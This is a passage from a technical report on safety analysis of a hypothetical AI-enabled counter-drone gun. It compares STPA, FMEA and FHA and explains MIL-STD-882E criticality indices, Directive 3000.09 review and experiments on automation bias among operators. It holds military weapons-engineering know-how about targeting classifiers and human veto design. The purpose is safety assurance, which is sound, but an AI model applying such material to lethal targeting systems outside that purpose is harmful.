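### Blind tests against real flaws

A better test is to give analysts a system that has already had an accident, without telling them what went wrong. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes such a test by Jamal and colleagues at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. None of these covered the need to cut off a seal gas supply when another unit shut down, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A team of qualified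 STPA practitioners later analysed the same system without knowing about the fire.

According to Leveson, both methods gave useful results and identified physical failures such as a blocked valve. She considers this the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. It shows why the number of findings is a poor measure, since 436 actions did not prevent the fire. But the design favours STPA, because HAZOP had already missed the flaw at this plant. A balanced comparison would also include plants where STPA had missed something and a HAZOP team did the later analysis.

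A project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same weakness. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops that 59 of the commission's staff attended. In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight people applied STPA to two real nuclear systems without being told about the systems' flaws. Every group found real flaws that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked. However, no group used another method, and a fresh group doing an FMEA, with an expert to answer questions, might have found some of the same flaws.

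The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, also ran a blind study on a reactor's coolant injection system. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* states that the study was meant to test which of several methods could identify the accident. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018), a set of slides, reports that STPA identified the problem.

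Leveson and Thomas wrote the STPA handbook, so the reported results of all three blind tests come from the method's own advocates. Sulaman and colleagues noted in 2017 that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA also involved STPA's developers. Leveson, in turn, complains that published comparisons with HAZOP often set expert HAZOP teams against STPA beginners and use very simple systems. Both criticisms seem fair, and they make it hard to say how much better STPA is, or whether it is better for every kind of system.

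The results are even harder to apply to the gun, because none of the comparisons above involved a weapon or focused on a learned component. The DeepSTPA study by Qi and colleagues did include a learned component, but it mainly compared the number of control actions in each version's diagram. Qi and colleagues expected a diagram with more control actions to lead to more unsafe ones, which is plausible but still a form of counting.

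### How far analysts agree

An analysis is less useful if another competent analyst would have produced a very different one. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other whole-system methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. They measured whether the same analyst got the same results on a second attempt, and how well the results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and they did not differ significantly on either measure in statistical tests.

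Different analysts also disagree. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme and Stanton), 30 expert analysts spent 180 hours applying three methods for explaining past accidents. One was CAST, which uses the same model of accidents as STPA. Agreement was again weak to moderate, although analysts using CAST agreed with each other significantly more than those using the other two. Analysts predicting hazards in a new weapon might agree even less, because they have less information than an accident investigator, who knows what happened.

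Combining several people's work helps. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with that method but that pooling their analyses significantly improved validity. When experts reviewed the apparent false alarms, they judged some to be possible real risks. In the nuclear workshops, teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

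The gun's team could therefore have three people list unsafe control actions separately, then merge the lists. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of noticing that the guard ignores aircraft behind the target. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Three software engineers from the same office would probably do worse because they would tend to overlook the same things. A helicopter pilot, a gunner and a machine-learning engineer would be a better choice.

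### Hours and staff

Published figures on effort are scattered and partly contradictory. In the student experiment, STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. The difference in time was only about two and a half person-hours for a group of seven. The groups had a two-hour limit, so those using STPA may have run out of time. Sulaman and colleagues estimated afterwards that their two analyses had taken about the same time. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods.

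These results may all be right for the systems studied. Fleming and colleagues, whom Sulaman's team cites, point out that an FMEA starts from every possible failure of every part, whereas an STPA analyst can stop adding detail once there is an effective countermeasure. FMEA should therefore take more effort relative to STPA as systems grow, so results from a small system such as a train door may not hold for larger ones.

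The clearest military figure comes from Kim's slides on using STPA for subsea equipment, which cite a 2006 paper by Pereira and colleagues. Two people spent three months applying STPA to the US missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analyses. They found so many flaws that deployment slipped by six months while engineers fixed them. The analysis probably took little effort compared with the repairs. A programme that schedules the analysis but leaves no time for redesign will be under pressure to accept the flaws the analysts find.

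Training adds to the time STPA takes. The nuclear seminars and workshops gave staff only a basic familiarity with the method, and Thomas contrasts them with an 80-hour course. Sending four people on that course would take 320 person-hours before any analysis began. A programme could save some of this time by hiring an experienced facilitator, and the commission's staff also found it important to have one.

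Filling in the worksheet may be the least expensive part of an FMEA for a learned component. The gun's dust row took one line to write, but someone had to collect and label recordings of 60,000 friendly tracks to get its error rate of 1 in 100. Each new condition, such as snow, requires more recordings. A budget based on the number of components would omit most of this cost because the classifier counts as only one.

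### Drafts by language models

Language models can cheaply produce a first draft of a hazard analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help apply a modified STPA to a simple application that recommends walking trails. They started with 20 groups of people whom the application might affect and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the 1,159 hazards into 50, while a person decided how much detail to keep.

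The researchers say that without the analysis they would not have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Other entries are less useful, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which names a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state. The paper does not compare the 50 hazards with an expert's list, so it is unclear how many are right or what the model left out. Models available in late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and might do considerably better.

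A team that wants to use a language model should therefore test it on its own kind of system. Suppose experts list 20 loss scenarios for the gun, and a model that has not seen the list drafts 60. The experts review the draft with the following result:

| Result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Valid and on the experts' list | 15 |
| Valid and new to the experts | 9 |
| Invalid | 36 |
| On the experts' list but missed by the model | 5 |

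The model found 75% of the experts' scenarios, and 40% of the scenarios in its draft are valid. The nine new scenarios are a real gain, but a scorer who counted everything outside the experts' list as wrong would have rejected them. The draft is not safe to use alone if the five scenarios the model missed include the helicopter behind the drone. Reviewing the draft at ten minutes per scenario would take ten hours, so much of the work moves from writing scenarios to checking them.

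Analysts who read a model's fluent draft first may correct its entries without asking what is missing, so it is safer for them to write their own lists and then use the model as an additional analyst. Merging entries also needs care, because a model that combines "fires at a helicopter in dust" and "fires at a paraglider" into "fires at the wrong target" removes the conditions that engineers need for testing.

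### A rule for combining the methods

The evidence is too weak to rank the methods, but it supports using more than one. In Sulaman's comparison, FMEA alone would have missed 11 of the 30 hazards, and STPA alone would have missed eight. EPRI-sponsored research also concluded that no single method was adequate for digital control systems, according to Clark (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia responded by combining STPA with fault trees.

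The main reason for combining FHA, STPA and FMEA is that they answer different questions:

| Question | Method | Finding for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions could cause serious harm, and which of them are learned? | FHA | A wrong label could kill a helicopter crew |
| Which commands could cause harm even if every part works? | STPA | Shells that miss a drone could hit a helicopter behind it |
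| In which conditions does a component fail, and how often? | FMEA | The classifier mislabels 1 in 100 friendly tracks in dust |

The FHA should come first, even though *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is the better choice. The FHA is the quickest way to find which functions need more work, and the effort MIL-STD-882E requires depends on the severity that the FHA establishes.

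A short FHA is enough for a learned function if the worst mishap it could cause, ignoring all safeguards, is Marginal or Negligible, and if its output does not affect a more dangerous function. For example, a short FHA would be enough if the base used machine learning to forecast how many lens wipers to order next year. It would not be enough for a program that decides when to clean the lens, because dust left on the lens causes the classifier to make more errors, and the gun may then fire at a helicopter.

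A full STPA with a component-level FMEA is justified if the worst mishap is Catastrophic or Critical and the learned output can influence a dangerous command, directly or through a person who relies on it. The gun's classifier meets this test. The corridor guard also protects against a Catastrophic mishap, so it belongs in the STPA, but engineers can check its rule in the code and do not need a table of error rates by condition. If the team cannot describe the operating domain well enough to identify the worst mishap, it should assume the function needs the full analysis until it can.

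The team can save effort by doing the STPA of the whole gun before the detailed FMEA. The FMEA can then start with the components and conditions that matter most in the loss scenarios. The FMEA results may in turn change the scenarios, for instance if tests show that the classifier also fails at dusk. If money runs short, it is better to drop the FMEA rows for minor damage than a whole method.

Before closing the analysis, the team should ask someone who has not seen the hazard log to spend a few days analysing the gun. If that person finds a way the gun could kill someone that is not in the log, the analysis is not finished.

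## Setting the level of rigor from severity and control authority

After using the hazard analyses to identify which software functions could kill someone, the gun's team has to decide how much checking each function needs. MIL-STD-882E sets this through the level of rigor, a set of analysis and test tasks for the programme to complete. These tasks depend on the severity of the worst mishap the function could contribute to and on the software's control authority, which is the extent to which it can cause a hazardous action before a person or another mechanism can stop it.

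### Why the standard does not use a failure probability

The Department of Defense does not think engineers can estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability. It says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data, because software is generally specific to one application. It therefore uses control authority in place of probability.

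A classifier is a partial exception, because engineers can measure its error rate. But the rate differs so much between clear air and dust that a level of rigor based on it would depend on the weather when the data were recorded. The connection between the label and the trigger does not change with the weather. Engineers can also determine it from the design before the classifier is trained, which helps because a contract has to list the tasks long before test results exist.

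The team still uses the error rate to place a mishap in the risk matrix, but not to set the level of rigor. A classifier reported to mislabel one track in a million gets the same tasks as one reported to mislabel one in a hundred, because the team needs those tasks to determine whether either figure is credible.

### The five control categories

The standard sorts software functions into five software control categories. In plain words, they are:

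| Category | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It controls potentially dangerous hardware, and there is no planned way for anyone or anything to detect an error and step in before the mishap. |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | It controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in. Or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent a mishap. |
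| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, and each hazardous condition has redundant, independent safeguards. Or it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several such safeguards. |
| 4 Influential | It supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap. |
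| 5 No safety impact | It controls no hardware that affects safety, and neither supplies nor carries information that does. |

The category depends on the function's place in the whole system. If the fire-control computer fires on a label from the gun's classifier without human approval, the label is in effect the decision to fire, and the classifier belongs in category 1. A supplier might argue for category 4 because the classifier only supplies information, but that overlooks how the system uses the label.

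Software can therefore change category without any change to its code. Suppose the team bought a classifier that sentries had used for years to label objects on a surveillance screen. It might have been in category 4 there, but it could be in category 1 when connected to a gun. The standard recommends reassessing the categories whenever a programme brings older software functions into a larger set of connected systems.

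### The matrix and the tasks

Category and severity together give the software criticality index. An index of 1 demands the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

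Moving from category 1 to category 2, which usually means giving someone or something a way to intervene, changes the index only in the Critical column. In the Catastrophic column the index stays at 1, presumably because the drafters did not want a single chance to intervene to reduce the required work when lives are at stake. If the worst mishap is Marginal, even fully autonomous software has an index of only 3, so the standard does not require analysis of its design or code.

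Each index has a minimum set of tasks, and a risk level that the programme must record if it leaves those tasks undone:

| Index | Minimum tasks | Risk level if the tasks are undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
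| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety | Not a safety matter |

The corridor guard shows how the four kinds of analysis differ. In the requirements analysis, an engineer asks whether "block fire at any target inside a corridor" is the right rule, and may notice that it doesn't cover aircraft behind the target. The architecture analysis covers how the parts connect, such as whether the guard shares a power supply with the computer it is supposed to restrain. The design analysis covers how each part works, such as what the guard does when the map file is missing. In the code analysis, an engineer reads the program to check that it does all this correctly.

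### What happens if the tasks are left undone

The criticality matrix does not measure risk, although it looks like the risk matrix. A function with an index of 1 needs a lot of work, but it may contribute very little risk once the programme has done that work.

The index becomes a risk level only if the programme leaves tasks unspecified or undone. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible official can decide whether to accept the risk at the level in the table. For a High or Serious risk, a user representative must also agree.

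These default levels imply an unstated probability. Suppose a programme skips every task for a category 4 function whose worst mishap is Catastrophic. The index is 3, so the programme records a Medium risk. In the risk matrix, a Catastrophic mishap is Medium only at probability level E (Improbable). Assuming so low a probability for untested software is reasonable only if operators catch nearly every wrong output.

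A learned component with an index of 1 may get the default level even if the programme is diligent. The Navy-funded study of delivery robots concluded that engineers probably can't carry out the code-level tasks on a learned function. Under a literal reading of the standard, the programme would then have to record the classifier's contribution as High. The standard does allow a programme to tailor these tables with its service's formal approval, which could permit substitutes for code analysis.

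### The gun in four configurations

The four designs below differ only in what happens between the label and the shot. The worst mishap in each is the loss of a crewed helicopter, so all four belong in the Catastrophic column.

| Design | What happens after the label "drone" | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | The gun fires immediately, and nobody has time to stop it | 1 | 1 |
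| Operator veto | The gun announces the target and fires after ten seconds unless the operator holds fire | 2 | 1 |
| Second independent check | A separate unit completes the fire command only if its own sensors agree | 3 | 2 |
| Advice only | The label appears on a screen, and the operator aims and fires | 4, on the most favourable reading | 3 |

The operator veto saves no analysis and adds some, because the team has to design and test the display and the hold-fire button. It also has a tactical drawback, since a drone flying at 30 metres a second comes 300 metres closer during the ten seconds. The team may still want the veto because it could make the mishap less likely and so lower the risk in the risk matrix. If the base's friendly aircraft were all uncrewed and worth $4 million each, and nobody was under the line of fire, the worst mishap would be Critical. The four designs would then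 have indices of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the veto would make the code analysis unnecessary.

With the second independent check, the index goes from 1 to 2 and the standard no longer requires code analysis. If the fire-control program has 30,000 lines and a reviewer reads 150 lines an hour, skipping that analysis would save 200 hours. The check has its own software, perhaps 3,000 lines. A cautious team would spend 20 hours reading it whatever its index, because the less rigorous analysis of everything else relies on the check.

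For the classifier, the same change removes the one task that engineers could not have done properly. A programme therefore has a strong incentive to argue for category 3, so a reviewer should examine that claim most closely.

Category 3 also requires safeguards for each hazardous condition, so one safeguard may not be enough. Suppose the separate unit sends a radio query and blocks the shot if the aircraft gives a friendly reply. This covers helicopters, but a paraglider carries no radio that can reply, so for paragliders the classifier stays in category 1 or 2 and its index stays at 1. The team could add a rule that blocks fire at slow objects, since paragliders fly at only about 10 metres a second, but the rule would also protect a hostile drone that hovers. Separate tests are needed to show whether an operator or a guard deserves the credit that a category gives it.

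"Advice only" is the hardest design to classify. The operator can avoid shooting down a helicopter by doing nothing, which fits category 4. But category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and elsewhere the standard uses that term only for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. A label that could get a helicopter crew killed is safety-critical information, which belongs in category 3 at best and gives an index of 2. The matrix does have a Catastrophic cell for category 4, so this strict reading may not be the intended one. It is safer, though, and adds one task, the design analysis.

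The required rigor could be higher still if the team logs missed drones as a hazard. If the operator relies on the screen to know that a drone is coming, a missing label means nobody fires in time and people in the barracks may die. This matches the second description of category 2, a display that an operator must act on immediately, so the index would be 1. An advisory classifier could have an index of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the hazard and on what other ways the operator has to find out about the drone.

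The actual gun has both an approval mode and an automatic mode. The standard requires analysts to assess each hazard across all modes. Unless engineers remove the automatic mode, the classifier therefore needs the level-of-rigor tasks for automatic fire, even with a promise to use that mode rarely.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons applies a different kind of scrutiny, in which senior officials review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Lawfare, a national security law publication, explains that the directive only sets out when a system needs extra review and neither prohibits nor permits any specific type, although people often take it for a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

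The Department of Defense's 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A general class such as "hostile drones" does not count as a specific group.

Autonomous weapons need the review unless they fall under an exemption. One exemption, which fits the gun almost exactly, covers operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied installation against time-critical or saturation attacks and engage only materiel (equipment rather than people). The operator must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a programme to document its claim to an exemption before formal development and again before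 fielding.

A design change can therefore affect the directive's review requirement without affecting the criticality index, or the reverse. Adding an operator veto can exempt the gun from senior review but leaves the index at 1. Adding an automatic second check raises the index to 2, but the gun still selects and engages targets by itself, so it needs the review unless an operator supervises it. The directive mainly addresses human judgment over the use of force, whereas an independent automatic check can reduce the rigor the index requires. Exemption from senior review does not mean that the software needs less analysis.

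Reviewers must verify, among other things, that a weapon's design accounts for risks to non-targets and that its testing is adequate for the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Before fielding, they also check that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the input data and how people use the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

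#### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It called for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is hard for a learned component to achieve.

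DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials as hurrying to meet the deadline. The lawmaker, US senator Gallego (2026), warned in a letter to the defence secretary that an update with significantly weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the targeting recommendations of decision-support software. He also raised the possibility that an enemy might deliberately trigger a friendly fire incident to make the United States lose access to foreign bases.

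The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions without replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further by treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Depending on the wording, the directive could then cover some advisory software, even though it fires no weapons.

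It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the new text. Before relying on the 2023 wording, a programme should check the Directives Division's website for changes, especially to the exemptions and the reference to MIL-STD-882E. A change to the exemptions would alter who reviews the gun, but its criticality index would stay the same.

### Other ways to scale the work

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons. It calls for effort in proportion to risk and puts into practice five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The team might therefore have to ask questions that the American index leaves out, such as whether the operator understands the score of 0.97 well enough to be responsible for the shot.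 However, the American table gives a more definite answer than a principle of proportionality can about whether someone must analyse the guard's design.

Some aviation schemes, including one in Army aviation, start by classifying AI by its role alongside the human. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for civil aircraft has three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with one, and advanced automation. Classifying by role helps analysts consider what the person needs in order to do their part, which they can mostly take for granted when using MIL-STD-882E's categories. But the level of rigor has to depend on severity as well as role, because an assistant that recommends targets can do far more harm than a fully automatic lens wiper.

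*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes from a team at the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It proposes a more open approach, in which a programme has to justify the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. It does this with an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each part. The programme prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it, in three phases.

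The framework requires a risk assessment but leaves the choice of method to the developer, so a programme could use the criticality index as part of its argument. The framework also counts harm to the mission. A missed drone and a civilian death that the commander foresaw but did not want would both clearly be harms under the framework, while MIL-STD-882E leaves both open to dispute.

An assurance case can address the particular weaknesses of a learned component. For example, if the claim covers "all weather" but the recordings contain no snow, the gap is visible in the argument. Kapusta and colleagues also make assurance depend on continued monitoring and retesting, because both the model and its surroundings may change. However, this flexibility means that two contractors with similar classifiers might do very different amounts of work and each write a persuasive case, whereas a fixed table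 gives an official a minimum to insist on.

Civil standards also have fixed scales, but use different inputs. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, has five levels based on how serious a failure's consequences would be. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D and none at level E. Control authority is not a separate input, but the safety assessment that sets the level takes account of the aircraft's architecture and what the crew can do.

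ISO 26262, for road vehicles, sets the level of rigor from severity, controllability (whether the people involved could avoid the harm) and exposure (how often the vehicle is in the situation where the failure would be dangerous). The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and below A only ordinary quality management is required. Using exposure to account for the operating domain could work badly for a learned component. If the gun's team treated dust as the dangerous situation, exposure would be 4%, and the worst ratings for severity and controllability would give level C. With the same ratings, a situation that arose more than 10% of the time would get level D. The scale would thus require less work for rare conditions, even though these are often the ones for which the classifier has the fewest training images.

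### Whether severity and authority are enough

Severity and authority leave out much of what makes a learned component hard to check. The corridor guard and the classifier could have the same index, although the guard is far easier to check. If engineers retrained the classifier every three months, they would produce 80 versions over a 20-year life, all with the same index, and the matrix does not show how much work to repeat for each. The Air Force apparently saw a need for more, since its 2021 draft of the next edition had an unfinished criticality matrix and index for AI.

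One argument for the scale is that harm depends on what the software can do and how bad the result would be. Nagy and Sivapragasam took this view when they found that the index stays the same whether or not a function uses machine learning. A network that orders lens wipers can't shoot down a helicopter, however unpredictable it is. A separate score for difficulty could lead a programme to assign its best engineers to an interesting but harmless component. It would also give analysts, who already disagree a good deal, another thing to disagree about.

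The standard also partly accounts for components that are hard to analyse. If the difficulty prevents the programme from completing the tasks, the programme records the risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low. But this works only if the tasks test the right things. An engineer could analyse the requirements and architecture of an advisory classifier, test it on 2,000 daylight pictures and consider all the tasks for index 3 complete without examining the training data or testing each condition separately, because the task list for that index requires neither.

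For automatic fire, the classifier already has an index of 1, and a third axis could not make it stricter, so the defenders are right about the index. But the critics are right about the tasks, because the team lacks a list of the work that a learned component needs.

### What a third axis would look like

A third axis could therefore mainly decide which tasks to add and how often to repeat them. Yes-or-no questions would probably be more consistent than a score from 1 to 10. The directive's list of changes that call for a new review is a useful starting point, because it already includes algorithms, environments and enemy countermeasures. The version below is invented:

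| Question | Answer for the gun's classifier | Task that a "yes" adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does any expected condition lack test data? | Yes, snow | Collect the data, or switch off automatic fire in that condition |
| Is the method, or this use of it, new to the people who will judge the evidence? | Yes, on the service's first gun of this kind | Have outside specialists review the data and the tests |
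| Will the component change between full analyses? | Yes, every three months | Repeat the tests for each condition before every release |
| Can an enemy alter what the component receives? | Yes, by changing a drone's outline | Test with targets that people have designed to deceive it |

The questions also work for conventional software. For the corridor guard, the answer to the third question would be "yes" because the airspace office keeps changing its map, and the added task would be to check each new map before the guard loads it. For a fitted table of aiming corrections, which would count as an AI Type on Nagy and Sivapragasam's score, all four answers might be "no", and the table would need no extra work.

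Where the index calls for less rigor, the axis could also make it stricter. A programme might move a function up one step if two or more answers are "yes". An advisory classifier would then go from an index of 3 to 2, which adds the design analysis and changes the default risk from Medium to Serious. The threshold of two is arbitrary, and a programme would have to set it before anyone knew the answers, or people would be tempted to choose one that suited the schedule.

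A programme that changed the index in this way would need its service's formal approval for a tailored matrix. Adding the tasks is simpler because the tasks for each index are only a minimum, so a programme manager can write the extra ones into the contract under the 2012 standard.

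## Testing the claim that a human or an independent guard limits the software's control

A programme can reduce the required analysis by showing that a person or a separate mechanism can stop the software from causing harm. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend this approach for machine learning, with category 3 (redundant fault tolerant) as the goal wherever a mishap could be Catastrophic. But they also point out that the learned component may be the only part of the system that reviews the data. In that case no person or other mechanism can detect its mistakes, and adding an approval button may change the category without making the system safer.

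### What an operator needs to stop a wrong shot

An operator can stop the gun from firing at a helicopter only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | Question for the gun's team | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can the operator look, decide and act before the shot, even with several tracks at once? | Timed trials at the busiest expected hour |
| Independent information | Does the operator have anything that does not come from the classifier's own picture? | A list of the source of each item on the screen |
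| Training | Has the operator practised on wrong labels as well as right ones? | Exercise records that include planted errors |
| A real option to refuse | Can the operator hold fire without special permission or fear of punishment? | Written orders, and interviews with crews |

The ten-second veto looks long enough for one target but not for three at once. Suppose the operator needs two seconds to notice the alert, four to study the picture and two to press the button, eight in all. If three tracks arrive together, studying the pictures alone takes 12 seconds, and the gun fires before the operator has looked at the third.

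Giving the operator enough information is harder than giving them enough time. In dust, the classifier's score is not independent evidence, because the classifier calculated it from the same blurred picture the operator sees. A flight schedule or a radio call from the pilot would be independent.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting advice from a machine that deserves more trust. Researchers have found both, and the results depend heavily on whether people can check the advice themselves.

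In the first of two simulated drone-strike experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had almost no way to check a robot's advice. The 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall the mark on one of them. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident to begin with. The experiment mainly tested memory, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to reproduce real target identification, but an operator looking at a shape in dust would be similarly unsure.

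In one experiment, people with military training followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public when they had enough information to check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model predicted switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

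Even 8.3% may be too low for the gun. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but the gun's operator sees the label from the start. Cadets whose first answer was already wrong also had no reason to switch, yet they still counted as not having followed the wrong advice.

The same study reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, which is probably far too high. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of the easier trials had AI advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, nearly all of these, so it must count people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with, which is not aversion.

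In the same study, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. If the gun's team tells operators that the classifier passed a demanding test, the operators may trust it more in dust as well.

In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), AI labels had no significant effect on officer trainees' decisions. Each trainee played a gunner who controls a weapon remotely and watched 12 clips of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, with a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. After finding no significant effect among 54 trainees, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 others. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%,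 and the labels still had no significant effect. The second round is closer to the gun's dust problem, but with only 27 people it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The largest military study found aversion to the software's advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), presents this as evidence against widespread fears of automation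 bias. The result shows which source participants trusted more, but not how often they would have approved a wrong target, which the gun's team needs to know.

Civilian research gives some support to the idea that expertise protects people from automation bias. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found this bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field.

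But experts can also be misled, especially by a system they have come to trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

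The classifier would average about 50 days between mistakes on friendly aircraft, so the gun's operator would have much longer to come to trust it than participants in any of the military experiments had. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A better classifier could therefore make the operator a weaker safeguard.

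Some answers that look like deference to AI are errors people would have made without it. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether faces were real or synthetic. When the AI guidance was wrong, participants gave the answer it suggested on 17.9 of 40 faces. But people in an earlier study who had no guidance were right about 67% of the time, which is about 13 errors in 40, so the wrong guidance added roughly five. Wrong guidance from humans had almost the same effect, with participants giving the suggested answer on 16.7 faces.

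Showing the operator a confidence score may not help. In an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no improvement in accuracy from displaying the automation's confidence. Showing the radar's measurement of the object's size and speed on the gun's screen would probably help more, because the operator can compare it with the label.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

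During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Engineers had programmed the criteria for identifying threats into the Patriot's computer, so machine learning did not cause the errors. But the official inquiries show how a human check can fail even when the crew follows its procedures.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence.

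All four conditions for a useful human check were weak or missing:

- The crew had about a minute. The board of inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
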